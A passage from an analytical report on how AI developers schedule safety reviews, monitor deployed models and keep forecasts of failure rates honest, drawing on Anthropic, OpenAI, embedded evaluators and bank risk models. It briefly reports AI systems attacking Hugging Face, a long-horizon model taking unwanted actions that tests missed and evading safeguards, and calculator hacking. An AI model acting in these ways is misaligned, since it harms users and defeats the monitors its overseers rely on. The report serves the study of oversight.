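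That is a good reason for a minimum interval, but it isn't evidence that the models had become more predictable, and people may reasonably be somewhat suspicious when a company doubles an interval after missing a deadline. Anthropic kept a second limit, which required it to repeat the assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, regardless of how much time had passed. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training efficiency. The current policy has no such limit and no rule for choosing between three months and six.

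### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties most of its work to releases. Before a covered deployment, the company measures the model's dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company reviews this list of categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", with no fixed deadline.

Two events led OpenAI to revise its framework in the summer of 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence indicated that its coming model Astra might reach the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier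 AI risk*, published in November, divided safeguards by stage (research, internal deployment and external deployment) instead of by calendar.

The review schedules at OpenAI and Anthropic have little connection with OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates. The schedules concern disasters, for which the observed count is normally zero, while the forecasts concern common failures such as harassment or calculator hacking, for which neither company has published a review date. Calculator hacking, in which a chatbot does its arithmetic in a browser, turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted, but none of the triggers described here would have required a review because the behaviour doesn't cause deaths.

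### A review brought forward by events

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unscheduled review. OpenAI had given some of its staff limited, monitored access to a new model that could work on a problem for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

Access returned in a limited form after OpenAI had done the following:

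1. It built new tests from the observed failures.
2. It trained the model further, partly so that it would remember its instructions during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it until the user has looked.
4. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.
5. It replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place.

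In the replay, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and kept monitoring. By 20 July, this arrangement had been in place for "several weeks" without a serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI gave no exact dates for pausing or restoring access.

OpenAI had no forecast for failures it had not thought of, so a missed forecast could not have triggered this review. Limiting the first deployment mattered more because it kept the number of users small while OpenAI learned how the model behaved.

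The evidence for restoring access is weaker. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these incidents, so replaying the same situations was likely to overstate how well they work. Unseen situations would have been a harder test. The clean record also covers only a few weeks. With the flat prior, that implies only an even chance of another equally long period without a serious circumvention. This is a good reason to keep access limited, as OpenAI did, and to schedule the next review within days or weeks.

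OpenAI published the conditions only after it had met them. If a developer decides before release what would justify pausing a model and which tests it must run before restoring it, the developer is less likely to lower the standard when staff want the model back.

### Fixed against adaptive schedules

The best argument for a fixed interval is that anybody can tell when a company has missed it. Anthropic could report that it was three days late because its policy set a specific interval. The revised US guidance no longer sets a deadline for banks, so a bank cannot be late under it.

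A fixed review schedule matters most where a company judges its own work. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in the company's safety roadmap are not hard commitments. Outsiders may be unable to judge the argument in a Risk Report, but they can check whether six months have passed since the last one.

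A fixed interval is also harder to manipulate, because the review date doesn't depend on the prediction or the reported failure rate. Suppose the retailer uses the staircase rule with a threshold of 80%, a prediction of 10 and a limit of 30. The true rate is 30, and a grader that finds 90% of failures reports 27. That is 85% of the distance from the prediction to the limit, so the retailer has to shorten the interval. With a worse grader that finds 60% of failures, the reported rate is 18, or 40% of the distance, and the retailer may lengthen the interval. The retailer could get the same result with the better grader by predicting 25 instead of 10, because 27 is 40% of the way from 25 to 30.

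But a company can exploit a fixed review date too. If it deploys a new model the day after a review, the model can run for the whole interval before anyone examines it. The company can also submit a report on time that contains very little.

The case for adaptive intervals is that systems differ. Suppose a company runs two assistants with the costs used earlier, $20,000 for a review and $500,000 for each month of undetected degradation. One has a hazard of 0.005 a month and the other 0.08. The cost rule gives these results:

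| Schedule | Combined monthly cost of reviews and expected harm |
|---|---|
| Four months for one assistant, one month for the other | $50,000 |
| The best shared interval, about 1.4 months | $58,000 |
| A shared interval of three months | $77,000 |

Separate intervals save 14% compared with the best shared interval, but only if the company knows both hazards, and the earlier calculations showed that learning a hazard can take years. The loss from choosing a poor shared interval is far larger than 14%. A company with little data can probably get much of the benefit by using a few risk classes with a sensible interval for each, as the device regulation does.

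Adaptive schedules also need good monitoring, which can take a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of its computing power. Adapting helps more when a system's hazard changes, for example because a supplier starts to replace its models more often. A fixed schedule would then stay wrong until somebody revised it.

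Most schedules in use combine the two. The EU's device rules set a maximum interval and let new findings bring an update forward. The medicines rules allow intervals longer or shorter than the default, but a regulator has to agree to any change a company requests. AI developers could copy this division of authority without an accurate formula. The retailer might set a maximum of three months, let any trigger bring the review forward automatically, and require approval from someone outside the product team to extend the interval.

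Treating the two directions differently makes sense because an extra review costs much less than a month of undetected degradation. At the costs above, an extra review a month before the next scheduled one is worthwhile if there is more than a 4% chance that the assistant is already outside its limit.

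## Institutional conditions for a trustworthy comparison

If a developer gets a longer review interval when the observed rate is below the prediction, it has an incentive to raise the prediction or lower the observed rate. A retailer that writes its own prediction and runs its own grader can do both without lying.

Besides predicting too high a rate, as in the staircase example, an organisation can define the failure narrowly. The retailer could count a false message only if the assistant fails to correct it later in the same conversation. The prediction and the count might then match perfectly while customers kept receiving false messages that the retailer didn't count.

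Choosing the measurement window after seeing the results is a less obvious way to pass the test, but an effective one. An assistant with a true rate of 18 failures per 100,000 stays below the test's threshold of 16 failures in only 29% of months. If the retailer waits six months and reports the best one, it has an 87% chance of passing.

There is also pressure to forecast low, because before release a low forecast makes the assistant look safer and may help the retailer get it approved.

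### What banks did with their forecasts

Banks have published enough data to show that their risk estimates can be too high or too low. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, compared daily results at Canada's six largest commercial banks with the banks' own 99% value-at-risk figures. Over 7,354 trading days, losses should have exceeded these figures about 74 times but did so only twice. The estimated overstatement ranged from 19% to 79% across the banks.

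Pérignon and colleagues attribute banks' overstatement of value-at-risk to extreme caution and a failure to allow for diversification. Suppose two trading desks each have a value-at-risk of $10 million. If their results are independent and normally distributed, their combined value-at-risk is about $14 million, because the desks seldom have their worst days together. A bank that simply adds the two figures reports $20 million, which is 41% too much. Fear of penalties is a poor explanation for the overstatement. Under the 1996 Basel rules, an accurate bank had about an 11% chance each year of a higher capital multiplier, and the most likely increase was 13%, whereas overstating value-at-risk by 19% raised the capital requirement by 19% all the time.

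A padded forecast is therefore not necessarily dishonest, but whatever the motive, it gives poor warning of rising risk. If losses are normally distributed, two exceptions in 7,354 days imply that the forecasts overstated risk by about 49%, so trading risk could have risen by about half before exceptions became as common as the rules allow.

The margin had disappeared by the financial crisis. In a student paper, *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng counted 47 exceptions in 4,340 days at five Canadian banks, where 43 were expected. The results were inconsistent from bank to bank.

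Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 15 large banks from 2002 to 2012 and found the opposite distortion. The banks averaged 0.62 exceptions a quarter, almost exactly what an accurate model would produce. But exceptions became more frequent in the quarter after a bank's equity capital had fallen, when it had most to gain from reporting a low risk figure. Bolder trading would not explain this because, as the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) points out, a change in risk-taking should change the size of the value-at-risk figure but not the frequency of exceptions. An AI developer's forecasts could likewise be accurate on average but too low for the one release it badly needs.

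Some banks also chose a measure of the outcome that made their forecasts look better. Value-at-risk is a forecast of trading losses, but Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested it against results that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading within the day. If trading loses $105 million and fees bring in $10 million, the recorded loss is $95 million, and losses appear to have stayed within a value-at-risk of $100 million. Their simulations showed that using such data can lead to faulty models being accepted.

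### Making an honest forecast the best one

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating what it really believes. The log-likelihood score that OpenAI's researchers used is one. For a forecast *f* and an observed count *x*, a simple version is

penalty = *f* − *x* ln *f*

If the retailer believes the rate is 10, its expected penalty is lowest when it forecasts 10. Forecasting 5 instead raises the expected penalty by 1.9 points, and forecasting 25 raises it by 5.8.

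The penalty score encourages honest forecasts only if nothing else depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 25 would also save the retailer a $20,000 review. The retailer would then do better by forecasting honestly only if each penalty point cost it more than about $3,400. The score also rewards accurate forecasts however high the rate is, so it can't replace a tolerance limit.

Penalties for underestimates and overestimates can also differ. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 proposal, Chan considers punishing underestimates of a model's capabilities more heavily because they may do more harm, but warns that this would encourage overestimates. For the retailer's earlier forecast, the gamma distribution with a mean of 10, the best figure to report is the median, about 9, if the penalty is proportional to the error and equal in both directions. If the penalty for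 underestimates is three times as large, the best figure is about 13, and if it is nine times as large, about 19. A reader who knows the ratio can allow for it, but asking openly for a median and an upper figure would be simpler.

Chan suggests guarding against padded forecasts by judging the reasoning behind them and penalising developers who consistently overestimate. Identifying consistent overestimation requires many forecasts. If errors in either direction were equally likely, 15 or more of 20 independent forecasts would be too high about 2% of the time. OpenAI's large misses for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, so they show no sign of padding.

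For a review schedule, the most useful protection is probably a tolerance limit that somebody outside the product team sets without looking at the prediction. The retailer can then shorten the interval when a count is well above the prediction, but lengthen it only after several months of measured rates comfortably below the limit. A padded prediction might still prevent an early review, but it could no longer be used to justify a longer interval.

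### Recording the prediction before release

Chan designed his "prediction evaluations" to find out whether a developer understands its model. In his example, a regulator builds new tests from those the developer has already run and describes the new tests in detail. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task, in a monitored environment where it cannot run the tests first. If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator might demand more testing, require stricter monitoring or block the release. A stricter standard would require the developer to predict better than a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size.

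Chan concedes that running more tests might be simpler than asking for predictions, and he leaves open who should administer the scheme. He compares predictions with further tests, but setting a review schedule requires comparing them with real use. Real use has the advantage that nobody can observe it before deployment. However, a developer can look at the first week's data before finishing its forecast, so the date of the forecast has to be beyond dispute.

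Before release, the retailer should therefore deposit a dated record of the whole prediction, including the grader's exact version and instructions. The record should also state the statistical test, the checks the retailer will use to explain a gap, the tolerance limit and who set it, and what follows from each possible result.

Whoever holds the forecast should be outside the company if possible, for example a regulator or a public archive. A developer that wants to keep its forecast secret until release can deposit a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, so the developer can't rewrite the forecast later unnoticed. But it could deposit hashes of four files, with forecasts of 5, 10, 20 and 40, and reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the holder has to publish how many hashes the developer deposited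 for each model.

Amendments should go into the record beside the original, each with its date, its reason and a statement of whether anyone had seen the outcomes. The developer should publish the comparison for every version, because the choice of version changed the results for GPT-5.4. An amendment made after the window opens should count only from the next window.

A later proposal, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), would give outsiders a larger part. It comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, and recommends that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims and report publicly. The proposal is meant for claims about models that secretly work against their developers, but the method would also suit a predicted failure rate with a date attached, which is unusually easy to falsify. GovAI also recommends that developers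 report how closely their models follow published specifications of intended behaviour. That would give outsiders an observed rate but no prediction to compare it with.

### Who holds the evidence

The retailer has the conversations, the payment records and the complaints. Its supplier knows how it trained the model, when it changed it and what it predicted from its own tests. If false refund messages double on the 14th of the month, the retailer may not know that the supplier changed the model that day, and the supplier may not know that any refunds went missing. Their contract should require the supplier to report model changes to the retailer, and the retailer to report missing refunds to the supplier.

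It should also require them to keep the logs for at least one full review interval. Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). A company that kept to this minimum and reviewed its system once a year would have deleted the first months' logs before the review, leaving nothing from those months to regrade.

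Outsiders usually see neither the pre-deployment predictions nor the observed behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll would like AI companies to build public sets of conversations from consenting users and check them against private data, especially for agents that use tools.

An outside reviewer may get documents without getting logs. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of an Anthropic Risk Report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can use such material to find weak arguments but would need logs to recount failures.

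However, nobody has to read private conversations to count failures. The developer could run an auditor's grader on its own logs and report only the totals, as suggested for the retailer's business customers. Adding a small random number to each total, a technique called *differential privacy*, would protect individuals further. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, which gives fairly strong protection if no customer can add more than one failure. With 10 expected failures, the noise raises the total's standard deviation only from 3.2 to 3.5. But if the developer split the total evenly among 20 products, each would have half an expected failure, and the noise's standard deviation would be nearly three times that.

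The auditor also has to know that the logs are complete. To check this, it could open ordinary customer accounts and hold 60 conversations with the assistant. If all 60 appear in the logs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of conversations are missing, as long as the developer can't recognise the auditor's accounts.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

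The terms differ a good deal. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo Research's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
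| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what its employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

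Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that assessors can talk freely only to employees approved in advance and can't read OpenAI's internal messages. One critic, Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote OpenAI's deployment-simulation paper and whom OpenAI has since dismissed, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

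None of these arrangements seems likely to test a forecast of failures in ordinary use. METR can't see Anthropic's customer data. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Six weeks would be long enough to check a forecast with a two-week window, like the one for GPT-5.4, if OpenAI also shared the production counts. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined, so readers could learn whether anyone had asked for those counts.

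Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that they should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff.

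Publication can also come late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before outsiders publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but a failure rate published late may describe a system that has since changed, so the report should give the dates of measurement.

All of this is voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. In Illinois, SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. An audit's value to the comparison will depend on its scope. If auditors checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety policy, they would test no forecasts unless the policy required some.

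### Who can change the interval

Somebody who finds a problem also needs the power to act on it. The rule suggested earlier for review dates, that only postponing a review needs outside approval, can be extended to the retailer's other decisions:

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Bring a review forward | Anyone who monitors the assistant, the supplier, or an automatic trigger |
| Restrict use, for example by sending all refund questions to staff | The employee on duty, without asking the product team |
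| Withdraw the assistant | A named senior manager or deputy |
| Restore it, lengthen the interval or raise the tolerance limit | Somebody outside the product team, in writing, after seeing the data |

Raising the limit belongs in the last row because it has the same effect as lengthening the interval. The retailer's power is also limited to its own website, and only the supplier can withdraw the model from every company that uses it.

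The American Medical Association adopted a similar principle for AI agents in October 2026. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes the association's rule that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The non-binding framework assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that basis, the retailer's supplier would be accountable for an unannounced change of model, and the retailer for a grader that could not see the payment records.

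Embedded evaluators have much less power than bank supervisors, who can forbid a bank to use a model. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, but the published terms mention no right to pause a model or bring a review forward. According to Clubic, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect.

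Governments can act through the courts, but usually after harm has occurred. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Whether monitoring continues after launch

A review schedule is of little use if people stop collecting data after launch, and there is some evidence from medicine that this happens. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

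The finding doesn't fully support Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live. A hospital may have had oversight that the researchers didn't describe, and a technical team may have monitored the system without clinicians. The sample is also only 12 deployments. Even if they were selected at random, the true share with formal oversight could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

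Evidence on outcomes is also scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. These figures show how rarely anyone publishes the results an outsider would need to check a manufacturer's claims. They don't measure monitoring directly, because a hospital can monitor a device without registering a trial.

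The retailer can make reviews harder to neglect by having the assistant's permission to operate expire when the next review is due. If everyone forgets the review, the assistant will switch off, and somebody will notice within the hour.
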